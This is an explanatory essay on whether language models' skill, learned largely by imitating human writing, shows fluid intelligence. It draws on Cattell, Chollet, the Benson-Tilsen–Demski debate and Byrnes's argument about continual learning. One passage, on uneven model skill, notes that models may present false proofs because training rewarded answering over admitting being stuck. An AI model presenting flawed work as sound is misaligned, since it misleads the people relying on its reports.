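# Does AI Skill Learned from Human Work Show Fluid Intelligence?

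## Fluid intelligence and how AI systems learn from human work

Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through new problems that stored knowledge does not solve. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill someone already has, along with the ability to apply them. Psychologists introduced the two terms in the 1940s to describe people. AI researchers now also use them in debates about machines, especially large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learned mostly from text that people wrote.

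A student who passes a hard mathematics exam has learned from a few textbooks and perhaps a thousand exercises, and people who can learn that much from so little can usually also handle problems they have never seen. A language model that passes the same exam has trained on a large part of the mathematics ever put online, including millions of worked answers. We can't tell from the mark alone whether the model reasoned its way through, as the student does, or adapted solutions to similar questions. The answer matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI's ability to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, because that range includes tasks for which nobody has written down a solution.

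### Cattell's two abilities

The terms "fluid" and "crystallized" ability come from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who in 1943 was trying to work out how to test adult intelligence. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) quotes the original definitions. Fluid ability is "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations" between any items, new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability originally built these habits, but using them no longer takes fresh insight. For example, an adult can divide by a half without having to puzzle out, as a child does, why the result is bigger.

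The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb presented a distinction similar to Cattell's, between "Intelligence A" and "Intelligence B", at the 1941 conference where Cattell also spoke. Brown concludes from their letters that Cattell adopted Hebb's idea and renamed it.

John Horn, a former student of Cattell's, had a puzzle that can be solved with either crystallized or fluid intelligence. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them are one-legged and wear a shoe, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can use crystallized intelligence and write an equation. A child too young for algebra might notice that the one-legged patients wear one shoe each and that the others average one each, since half wear two and half wear none. Both get 100, so the answer alone doesn't show which method was used.

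*Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 1963 paper in which Cattell described fluid intelligence as a capacity to solve novel problems independently of crystallized intelligence. Cattell also explained how one ability contributes to the other, in what is now called investment theory. People use their fluid ability to learn, and crystallized ability accumulates as a result. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* (Ganzach, 2021) quotes Cattell as saying that this year's crystallized level is "a function of last year's fluid ability level" and of last year's interest in school work.

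### Why knowledge is a fair sign of reasoning in people

If investment theory is roughly right, extensive knowledge is evidence of the ability used to acquire it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general capacity to learn that would also have been useful for many other things.

Measures of fluid intelligence correlate with measures of learned knowledge and skill. Ganzach analyzed test scores from more than 11,000 young Americans, using two tests of mental speed to stand in for fluid ability because the data held no pure measure of it. Scores on this measure correlated at 0.67 with word knowledge and 0.64 with arithmetic reasoning, but only at 0.38 with knowledge of cars and workshops. *Relation between fluid intelligence and mathematics and reading comprehension achievements* summarizes a meta-analysis by Peng and colleagues, who pooled many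 such studies. They found a moderate, consistent link between fluid intelligence and school achievement, stronger for word problems than for plain calculation.

The evidence that fluid intelligence drives the growth of crystallized intelligence, as Cattell predicted, is weaker. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) tested 341 German students twice, a year apart. Students with higher fluid intelligence at the start did not gain significantly more crystallized intelligence over the year. The paper also reviews eight earlier studies that followed young people over time. Most of those that tested this effect found it, one found the reverse, and the paper describes the evidence on Cattell's theory as a whole as largely inconclusive. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* describes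 a rival account, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow and no single ability drives the rest.

The direction of cause hardly matters when we infer a person's reasoning ability from their knowledge, because the two go together either way, but it matters a great deal when we extend the inference to a machine. If knowledge indicates fluid ability because people need fluid ability to build it, then knowledge acquired in another way is not the same evidence of fluid ability. Even among people, how well knowledge indicates fluid ability depends on opportunity. Ganzach found that fluid ability made more difference to some kinds of knowledge when a person's parents had more education, presumably because there was more around to learn from. Such differences are at least limited among people, since no one reads the trillion or more words that a language model may be trained on.

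### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a definition that puts opportunity into the measure itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. With the symbols put into words, the formula is:

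Intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × Σ Pr(C) × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

*Value* is how much one cares about the task, and *skill* is the level that counts as solving it. C stands for a course of training that gets the system to that level, and Pr(C) for the chance of that course occurring, so a learner that only sometimes succeeds scores lower. The remaining terms all refer to the shortest computer program that solves the task:

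- *Priors* are the share of that program which the system in effect contains before training starts.
- *Experience* is the relevant and new information that training supplies, measured against the length of the same program.
- *Difficulty* is the share still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that handled the training examples perfectly.

Chollet illustrates difficulty with a learner that sees two labeled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is labeled true, so the rule fails. A learner that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. When the shortest rule from training still works on new points, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

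The measure divides skill by exposure, so other things equal, a system that needs twice the exposure to reach the same skill scores half as high. Skill alone counts for little because a developer with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill.

Cattell counted knowledge as one of two kinds of intelligence, whereas Chollet treats skill as a product of intelligence rather than a part of it. Chollet's efficiency measure also covers memory and learning strategies, along with fluid intelligence. Cattell's abilities are traits that psychologists infer from differences between people's scores, while Chollet's measure is defined for a single system over a chosen range of tasks, without reference to a population.

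Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. It serves instead as a guide for designing tests, including his own ARC puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in question-and-answer form, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill acquisition, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

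### How a current model learns

Applying either idea to a language model requires knowing where its skill came from. Developers do not publish their full training methods, and they mix and repeat stages, but four stages are standard.

**Pretraining** is the first and by far the largest in data. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training minimizes this loss:

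L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. In the sentence "She filled the kettle to make tea," if the model has read up to "make" and gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, that position adds −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, to the sum. A probability of 0.05 would add about 3.0. After each batch of text, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

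People wrote nearly all of the training text, although developers now add some that earlier models generated. None of it comes from the model's own attempts. The model is trained to predict the next token, and the same prediction gets the same loss whether the model worked out the next step of a proof or had seen the proof before.

Wigbels and colleagues gave 36 general-knowledge questions to 316 adults and to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that they had trained further on similar questions. On the 12 questions that were already public, the model got 81% right and the people 63%. On the 24 that the researchers had written but not published, the model got 60% and the people 65%. The two sets were about equally hard for people, so the model's drop probably reflects contamination. The public questions, or close copies, may have been in its training data. The study covers only one very small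 model and a short quiz, but the public questions seem to have overstated the model's knowledge while measuring people's fairly.

After pretraining, developers use **fine-tuning on demonstrations**. A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question, so developers collect examples of requests with good responses, produced by hired writers, subject experts or a stronger model. They train the model on these examples with the same loss as in pretraining, usually counting only the response tokens. As in pretraining, the model does not learn from its own attempts. Pretraining on human text and fine-tuning on human demonstrations are both imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what people wrote or did.

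In **learning from human ratings**, the model starts to write answers that are used in its own training. It writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. If the reward model scores two answers a and b, its predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a−b)), so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance. The main model then generates new answers, and the software adjusts that model's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. People still set the standard, but because they judge answers instead of writing them, they can reward an answer they could not have written, or one that only looks right. Some developers have another AI do part of the rating, following rules that people wrote.

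The last stage is **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, which replaces the rater with an automatic check. The model gets a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests that the code must pass. It makes, say, sixteen attempts, often with long written reasoning. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. In a common version of the method, the software raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. If all sixteen fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

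In this kind of training, people supply the problems and the checks, and a model shaped by human text makes the attempts. The model produces the solutions itself, and they may be unlike anything a person has written. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, attribute dramatic gains in logic and mathematics to this training combined with extra computation when the model answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ability or mostly makes the model better at using what it gained from pretraining.

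### Weights and the prompt

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed, however much people use it. But the model can still learn something new within a conversation. Suppose a prompt says that in an invented language the plural of *blick* is *oblicka* and the plural of *tarp* is *otarpa*, then asks for the plural of *fen*. A current model will answer *ofena*, using a rule that was not in its training text. Learning a task from material in the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The model loses the rule when the conversation ends, unless other software saves a note of it and adds the note to a later prompt.

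Weights and in-context learning correspond only loosely to crystallized and fluid intelligence, because the procedure a model uses to learn from a prompt is also stored in its weights. The model learns that procedure during pretraining.

Chollet's scheme has a similar complication. It separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" that the system produces for a particular task. In Chollet's own example, the algorithm that trains a neural network to play a game is the system, and the finished network is only a skill program. A finished language model fits both descriptions. As the product of training, it would be a skill program, and asking about its intelligence would be a mistake. But it can also take in examples of a new task and handle the next case, which is what Chollet requires of a system. One could therefore measure the efficiency of the training process,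 which uses trillions of tokens, or of the trained model, given a few examples, and the two scores can be very different.

### Whether the vocabulary fits machines

Some researchers apply Cattell's terms directly to models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that most benchmarks let a model draw on crystallized knowledge from pretraining, so they built ProofGrid, a set of abstract logic proofs that they say requires fluid intelligence. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, had scored about 22% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with about 19% for the average team of human mathematicians, but it ranked in the bottom half of 24 models on ProofGrid. A model can therefore do well on one kind of test and relatively poorly on the other. It is less clear that ProofGrid measures fluid intelligence, because some models planned a proof well but then made mistakes writing out the steps.

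A more basic objection is that psychologists based the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence on human data, and a language model's abilities may not divide the same way. *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence* (Ghisletta and Lecerf, 2018) describes two patterns that support the distinction. The first is in how people's scores on many tests vary together, and the second is that fluid scores fall from young adulthood while crystallized scores hold steady or rise. Language models do not age, so they cannot show the second pattern. Critics of the theory say that even in people, fluid ability is hard to distinguish in practice from a single general factor.

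Hebb saw the problem in brain-injured patients. One of them, R.M., had part of the right temporal lobe removed in epilepsy surgery. In Brown's account, R.M. scored well above average on language tests but below average on tests without language, and completely failed one of the latter. Someone who had only talked with R.M., or had given only the standard intelligence test, would have seen nothing wrong. Hebb proposed that abilities mature together in a growing child, so one is a good guide to another, and that injury breaks this connection. A language model doesn't develop as a child does, so its skill with language may not be a good guide to its other abilities.

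The evidence on models is mixed. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one general factor, much as psychologists find in people. That could mean the models share something like general intelligence, or merely that larger models with more training do better at everything. The researchers then gave ten models, most of them from 2025, adapted versions of three psychological tests. One was a matrix puzzle, the standard measure of fluid intelligence, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid and fills in the missing cell. People did far better when the grid held pictures (81%) than when it held strings of symbols (about 44%), while models did better with the symbols.

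In a second test, people and models searched boxes for hidden tokens. People lost points mainly by forgetting where they had looked. The researchers gave the models the full list of past moves in every prompt, but several still did badly when the boxes were shown as images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

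The human groups were tiny, with nine people for the symbol puzzles and eleven for the boxes, and newer models surely score differently. But the same test was hard for people and models for different reasons, which makes it difficult to interpret a model's score the way a psychologist interprets a person's. This is less of a problem for Cattell's basic question, whether a system solves problems that its stored knowledge does not cover. That question requires no assumptions about factors or aging, but one has to know what the system has stored, which is hard to find out for a model trained on much of the internet.

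## The argument that copied skill is weak evidence of fluid intelligence

Most of what a language model has stored came from human writing, though nobody can list all of it. Some researchers therefore conclude that a model's skill, however impressive, is weak evidence of its fluid intelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued for this at length in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski, another AI risk researcher, who thought general intelligence was much more likely to come soon than Benson-Tilsen did.

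### From fluent answers to understanding

Someone who can talk fluently about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can probably also recognize one of its structures in an unfamiliar problem and say roughly what changes if you drop one of the rules. This is a safe inference about people because almost nobody learns to talk that way without working through the ideas. It fails for a language model, which has trained on an enormous number of fluent explanations and can produce another whether or not it can apply the ideas.

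Demski had seen this happen, despite disagreeing with Tsvi about what it implies. Demski could use a model as an interactive textbook on category theory and find no mistakes. But the model made basic errors when a question was a little different from those in textbooks. Its proofs of new theorems looked plausible but usually contained a bad step, most often one that assumed the conclusion. These examples are dated, since models have become far better at proofs, but they show why fluency alone is weak evidence of fluid intelligence.

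The argument has five steps:

1. In people, skill in a field is good evidence of fluid intelligence, because people normally need fluid intelligence to acquire the skill.
2. A language model can acquire the same skill by another route, because it trains on a huge number of examples of people using it.
3. Those examples mostly record finished ideas and leave out the thinking that produced them.
4. A model could therefore learn to reproduce the ideas without gaining the ability to come up with them.
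5. So the model's skill is much weaker evidence of fluid intelligence than the same skill would be in a person.

Much of this argument depends on whether text leaves out the thinking behind it. Tsvi says that a few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, have written about how they think, but that nearly all the others leave out the process of discovery. Readers get the proof without the failed attempts or the hunches that led its author to abandon them. That seems right about journals, but models also train on online forum threads in which people get stuck and start again.

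Tsvi uses this argument to support a larger one. He thinks general intelligence probably depends on several ideas about how learning and thinking work. A computer doesn't have those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. So he thinks we should want positive evidence before believing that today's AI has most of them. If skillful output isn't strong evidence, he doesn't see what else is, and he draws conclusions from this about how long general intelligence will take.

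### The missing update

When a model does something impressive, people raise their estimate of the model, and Tsvi agrees that they should. But he thinks they should also lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task requires, which they usually fail to do. He calls this second revision the missing update. For example, playing chess well once looked like a mark of general intelligence, but then programs beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

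Someone who had never heard of a search engine could type in a few words and get back a superb poem. If they didn't know that the machine had only found a poem written by a person, they might conclude that computers had learned to write poetry. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2023), described language models as "extremely flexible, fuzzy, compressed search engines". He had noticed that the models of the time failed at fairly simple puzzles that require backtracking, unless they had been trained on something similar.

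A search engine returns a page that somebody wrote, whereas a language model composes text that may be new and can apply a new rule given in the prompt. But an observer could easily overestimate both because it's hard to see how much of the work other people had already done.

The missing update needs independent support, or it becomes circular. Suppose someone assumes that models can't reason, and infers that any exam a model passes must not require reasoning. No exam could then change that person's mind. Tsvi does offer independent support, saying that models do poorly on truly new tasks, that they need far more data than people do, and that a person who knew everything a model knows could do many things the model can't. Demski accepted all three claims as true of the models of 2025, and admitted having expected such fluent conversation to come with much more understanding.

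Demski had another explanation for the surprise, though. AI may be like the first airplanes, which flew badly and then improved. Perhaps fluency and understanding do go together, and people were wrong only to expect them to appear at the same time.

### Copied and originary ideas

Tsvi cares more about where a learner got an idea than about whether the idea is new to the world. He calls an idea *originary* if the learner came up with it, even if thousands of others had it before. In his example, a small child works out the idea of a chair largely alone and later attaches the word "chair" to it. A language model mostly gets the concept from people who already have it.

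One reader of the debate objected that hardly any humans advance a field, so it seems unfair to demand this of an AI. Tsvi replied that almost every child has the ability he means. He said children rarely discover anything new to the world, because others have already made the same discoveries, but they build their ideas by much the same mechanism as a scientist. He offered this as an observation and cited no experiments on how children learn.

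If he is right, rediscovering an old idea would be good evidence of fluid intelligence, as long as the learner had no chance to copy it. For example, a researcher could remove all mention of angular momentum from a model's training text and see whether the model works the idea out. Tsvi also mentions Cantor's diagonal argument, the nineteenth-century proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. A system that came up with it from scratch would impress him.

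In practice it's hard to say which ideas are copied. Demski pointed to an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which was not in that data. Demski took this as a sign of a little creativity. Tsvi thought the model had only attached a label to a concept it already had. Both readings have some merit. The model had to infer which function it was dealing with, which isn't copying, but it could build the answer from operations it had already learned.

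### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much training on worked answers could matter. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 test-takers, 20% have strong fluid intelligence. Strong reasoners pass a hard exam 50% of the time and weak ones 2% of the time, so 100 of the 200 strong reasoners pass, along with 16 of the 800 weak ones. If all you know about someone is that they passed, the chance that they reason well rises from 20% to 100 in 116, or about 86%.

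If all of them then trained for years on worked answers to similar questions, the pass rates might rise to 95% for the strong reasoners and 80% for the weak ones. In that case, 190 strong reasoners and 640 weak ones would pass, and a pass would raise the chance that someone is a strong reasoner from 20% to only about 23%.

| | Strong reasoners who pass | Weak reasoners who pass | Chance of strong reasoning after a pass | Chance after a fail |
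|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preparation | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |
| Training on worked answers | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |

The general rule is:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of strong reasoners ÷ pass rate of weak reasoners)

The ratio in brackets falls from 25 with ordinary preparation to about 1.2 after training on worked answers. The training raises everyone's marks, and the exam almost stops distinguishing the two groups.

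Passing more exams may add little evidence, because the results are probably not independent. A weak reasoner that passes one exam because the training data covered it will tend to pass the others for the same reason. If ten exams were independent, and 95% of strong reasoners and 80% of weak ones passed each, passing all ten would raise the chance that a model is a strong reasoner from 20% to about 58%. In the extreme case, where the same 95% of strong reasoners and the same 80% of weak ones pass every exam, ten passes raise it only to 23%, the same as one pass. Tsvi similarly says that the growing range of things models can do adds little to the case for general intelligence if all of it lies within what people already knew.

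The 80% is the most disputable number here. If weak reasoners would pass only 5% of the time, even after training on everything available, a pass would raise the chance to about 83%. So a person can accept that models learned from human work and still reject the argument, by saying that no amount of copying gets a weak reasoner through this particular test. That is easier to believe of an open problem in mathematics, which has no solution to copy, than of a school exam, since thousands of similar exams are online. Even so, the methods that solve the open problem may turn out to be in the literature.

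### Weak evidence and missing ability

If a model's skill is weak evidence of fluid intelligence, it doesn't follow that the model has none, though people often confuse the two conclusions. In the example, a pass raised the estimate from 20% to 23% even after all that training. It could not have lowered the estimate, because strong reasoners still pass more often than weak ones.

Weak evidence changes people's estimates only slightly, whether those were high or low. Someone who started out 70% confident that an AI has fluid intelligence, perhaps because they expect that any system good enough at predicting text will learn to reason, would end at about 73%. The argument gives them no reason to drop to 20%. To show that the AI lacks this ability, a skeptic needs other evidence, such as failures on tasks that any system with the ability should manage.

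Tsvi objected when Demski described him as thinking that language models have only crystallized intelligence. He credits a finished model with "a tiny but nonzero amount of fairly fluid intelligence", probably of an odd shape, and the whole system that trains it with somewhat more. He thinks the amount is tiny partly because of what models fail to do, and partly because of his prior belief that general intelligence is hard to build. Demski thought Tsvi relied too heavily on this prior.

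### Uneven skill as evidence

The last column of the table helps explain why skeptics pay so much attention to failures. When a system has been trained on worked answers, a fail cuts the chance of strong reasoning from 20% to about 6%, a much bigger change than a pass produces.

Language models can do very well on some tasks and badly on others that seem similar or easier. Researchers call this jaggedness, and it is itself a reason to think copied skill is weak evidence of fluid intelligence. People who understand a subject tend to make their mistakes on the harder questions. If a model answers a graduate-level question well but gets a simple variation of it wrong, the good answer probably depended on something narrower than understanding.

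The reader who had objected that few humans ever advance a field also pointed out that people who do well on school math tests still make basic arithmetic mistakes. Demski agreed that mistakes alone prove little, but thought that models and people show different patterns of mistakes. Demski had the impression that people's errors rise gradually as the numbers in a sum get longer, while a model's accuracy drops sharply at some length, but hadn't tested this carefully.

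Jaggedness has other explanations. A model may fail at a video game because it reads the screen badly, or give a false proof because training rewarded it for answering the question as asked and never for admitting that it was stuck. Demski favored this last explanation for the bad proofs. If strong reasoners would fail for such reasons as often as weak ones, a failure doesn't change the 20%. So a failure can count against a model's reasoning only after someone checks that faulty reasoning caused it.

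Tsvi also expects jaggedness because of how developers train models. Evolution shaped human brains by how whole lives turned out over decades, whereas developers mostly train models on short tasks with a clear result. Models should therefore be better at those tasks than at long or vague ones. Benchmarks have the same bias, since their tasks have to be fairly short and easy to score. On this account, models score high partly because benchmarks test the kinds of tasks that developers can train them on.

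### "Capabilities" as a single quantity

If skill is this uneven, saying that a model has more or less "capability" can mislead, because it implies a single scale. Demski opened the debate with such a scale. It placed the writing of GPT-1, from 2018, at about elementary-school level, GPT-2 at middle-school level and GPT-3 at high-school level. GPT-4 was like an undergraduate in every subject at once, and Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was like a graduate student. On this scale, the obvious next step was a system better than any human. Demski presented this as a naive argument and gave it up, at least in that form, after Tsvi replied that systems trained on human work might well stall around the human level.

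Tsvi thinks the comparison with students holds in some respects, but that the ways it fails matter most. He compares the forecast to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage go from one to two to four to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only through engines and other inventions. He likewise expects AI to keep improving, but doubts that the ideas behind its recent improvement will get it to general intelligence.

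Demski had compared AI to water rising against a dam. Tsvi answered that the recent rise came from a second dam upstream, which someone had now opened fully. The water behind that second dam was human writing, which developers could use up only once. Demski thought that plenty of that water had yet to arrive. Tsvi is right that a trend is a good guide to the future only while its cause continues, so a forecast has to identify why capabilities went up.

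### The "mostly crystallized" hypothesis

A milder version of the argument treats crystallized and fluid intelligence as two ends of a continuum instead of sharply separate kinds. Shortcuts that work only in familiar cases, such as recognizing a riddle and giving its usual answer, are at the crystallized end. An understanding of the world deep enough that a system can invent the tools it needs in an unfamiliar situation is at the fluid end. Patterns of thought that serve a few dozen or a few thousand tasks fall in between. On this view, a system is more fluid the more tasks it can cover with the same small set of patterns.

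By 2026 some people who follow AI closely suspected that language models' intelligence is closer to crystallized than fluid, though not purely crystallized. On this hypothesis, models do generalize, but less far than a person with the same knowledge would, so they improve mainly where they get more data. They would then improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where developers can generate endless exercises and check the answers automatically. They would improve more slowly at skills for which data is scarce or slow to collect, such as running an organization well.

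Supporters of the hypothesis concede that some evidence counts against it. General-purpose language models have become much better at chess since 2023, although the number of chess games in their training text has probably changed little. Models also tend to do better when they reason for longer before answering. If they were only retrieving stored answers, the extra time should soon stop helping. They also play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, reasonably well without special training.

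None of this is decisive, because a longer chain of reasoning can consist of familiar steps, and a system could learn general habits of careful work from mathematics and then apply them to chess. But a habit that carries over from mathematics to chess is partway along the continuum. The graded version is therefore harder to refute than the all-or-nothing one, and easier to accept, because it leaves open how much fluid intelligence there is. The hypothesis is still testable, because it would be wrong if models soon became good at many things for which nobody has gathered or generated data.

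### Models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, reached a related conclusion with two colleagues in the journal *Science* in 2025. They argued that large AI models are a new kind of cultural and social technology, and that it is a mistake to think of them primarily as intelligent agents. The models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies did before in different ways.

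On this view, a language model's fluency is impressive in roughly the way a great library is, because it reflects the intelligence of an enormous number of people. This fits the claim that copied skill is weak evidence of the copier's own ability, and it explains how a system could be extremely useful and greatly change society without much fluid intelligence.

The view describes pretraining better than later stages of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces its own solutions as well as passing on other people's. A system can also be both a cultural technology and a reasoner. People are somewhat similar, since they learn most of what they know from others, and we don't treat that as evidence that they can't think.

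### What would count against the argument

A common complaint about skeptics is that they keep changing the standard. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay on whether language models can do general reasoning, describes a pattern in which people such as the AI critic Gary Marcus say that models can never do something, and then the next version does it. In the debate with Tsvi, Demski worried about a "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. Creativity can be defined in many ways, so a skeptic can always choose a definition that AI hasn't met yet.

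Some skeptical forecasts have failed. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis predicted in 2025 that the models up to GPT-6 would bring small improvements and "nothing paradigm-shifting". That is hard to reconcile with a result from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry that had been open for 80 years (Schneier 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*).

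Cole Wyeth, a reader who joined the debate, thought that the models of 2025 were hopeless at acting on their own, citing one that had run a small vending-machine business badly. Wyeth suspected that they therefore lacked skills that original thinking requires. When another reader asked what would change this view, Wyeth took a risk that skeptics often avoid and named a threshold, which was success at realistic software tasks that take a skilled person 8 to 16 hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take such a person a day or more, so they seem to have reached it.

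Tsvi was more reluctant. He called the demand for concrete predictions "annoying" when people use it to avoid engaging with an idea that is still hard to put into words. He did nevertheless list three things that he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting as those of human mathematicians
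- do insightful science on their own
- match the language models of the time after training on 300 times less data

He later said that 1,000 or 3,000 times less might have been a better figure. He was really asking whether a model could reach that level from about ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by 40.

The list doesn't include proving theorems. That omission matters because theorem proving is where AI has since challenged skeptics most, and Tsvi had distinguished between grinding through a problem and creating new concepts before the biggest results came. In 2025, a reader asked him about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the best ones. It had found a way to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications than any previously known method. The result didn't change Tsvi's view.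 He expected AI to make many gains wherever progress comes from grinding through something like algebra, but he said that an AI producing new concepts by itself would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence.

Someone later asked him whether AI solutions to open problems on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list had changed his mind. He answered "Very little" and added that the results were hard to evaluate and that he hadn't studied them.

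In August 2026, Schneier sorted the year's mathematical results so far in a way that fits this position. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and the others applied known techniques to problems where experts hadn't thought to use them or hadn't tried.

Even so, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture challenges the argument more than exam results did. Nobody had settled the question in 80 years, so there was no worked answer to copy. In terms of the earlier example, weak reasoners should pass far less than 80% of the time, unless the missing piece was a combination of known methods that a long enough search would find. A skeptic can believe it was, but mathematicians can check that claim by reading the proofs in question.

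Tsvi has required new concepts from the start, so he hasn't changed his standard on this point, but he has left himself some room to change it. He said he would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians began to take many concepts from AI reasoning and use them in their own theories. But he added that it might then turn out that some interesting concepts can be found without much general intelligence. That would be another missing update, and the argument includes no rule for when to stop making such updates.

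## The argument that the ability to learn cannot be copied

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in his March 2026 essay "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn" that a model trained to imitate people can pick up what they know at a given moment, but not their ability to go on learning for years afterwards.

Researchers call this ability continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Language models mostly lack it, and many proposals treat the lack as a memory problem to be solved with longer prompts or better notes. Byrnes thinks these proposals miss most of what people do when they learn.

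### What a fixed network would have to imitate

Byrnes's standard examples of a real learner are the deep Q-network of 2013, which learned to play Atari games, and AlphaZero, from 2017, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Each program has one procedure for choosing the next move and another that permanently changes the weights so that later moves will be better. Both started from random weights and got better the longer they ran. They found strategies nobody had shown them, and new learning built on old. Byrnes believes the human brain learns in broadly the same way. He says no set of notes could replace the 20 years it takes a 15-year-old to become a world expert.

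Suppose a deep Q-network plays Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and improves over a million rounds. Someone trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the Q-network's moves, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. The transformer may play as well as the Q-network did at the end. But if the Q-network had continued for another ten million moves, it might have discovered new strategies. Byrnes doesn't think the transformer would discover them.

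Over those ten million moves, the network would keep changing its weights, and each change would depend on the earlier ones. The transformer's weights no longer change, so to match the network it would have to work out the effect of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while it reads a prompt. In effect, it would have to run a second network inside itself, along with that network's training procedure.

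Byrnes concedes that imitation would work for a computer with unlimited power, which could consider every possible program, find the one that produced the moves (a network in training) and run it. But training a transformer can only find the fixed set of weights that best matches the moves. He concludes that the only practical way to learn what millions of steps of learning lead to is to carry them out with weights that change, which means running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

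Applied to people, the argument is that a model could imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory. But it couldn't imitate the process that changed him during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to years of work on something new.

Byrnes's argument applies to long stretches of learning. He accepts that in-context learning can mimic a small number of weight updates, so a future model might match what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute. He doesn't think it could match what they would do in a sealed building over a century, because in that time they would found new sciences.

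Byrnes doesn't say where between a minute and a century the limit falls. One reader suggested that ten years ago the same reasoning would have seemed to rule out a model that could do eight hours of expert programming, which involves finding your way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that this shouldn't count as learning, because someone who had read code day and night for 100 years could do such tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but his answer makes the claim hard to test on ordinary work, because training has covered so much that almost any success could be due to it.

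### The linear-algebra thought experiment

Byrnes's own test avoids this problem by keeping the relevant knowledge out of the training data. For example, researchers could train a language model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices) and nothing that depends on it. They would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and see whether the model can answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the ideas further.

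Byrnes predicts that a model can't learn linear algebra from a textbook while its weights stay fixed. The subject consists of many concepts that are explained in terms of one another, such as rank, determinants and eigenvectors. To a newcomer, almost any sentence from the middle of the book connects one meaningless term to another. A human student gets past this because her brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that baffled her in the first week makes sense in the fifth. The model's weights don't change as it reasons, even over 10,000 words.

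He adds that the student's notes matter much less than the change in her brain. If she could send the notes back in time to herself before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks of study. A textbook is much like notes from someone who already understands the subject, and people don't learn mathematics by owning textbooks they haven't read.

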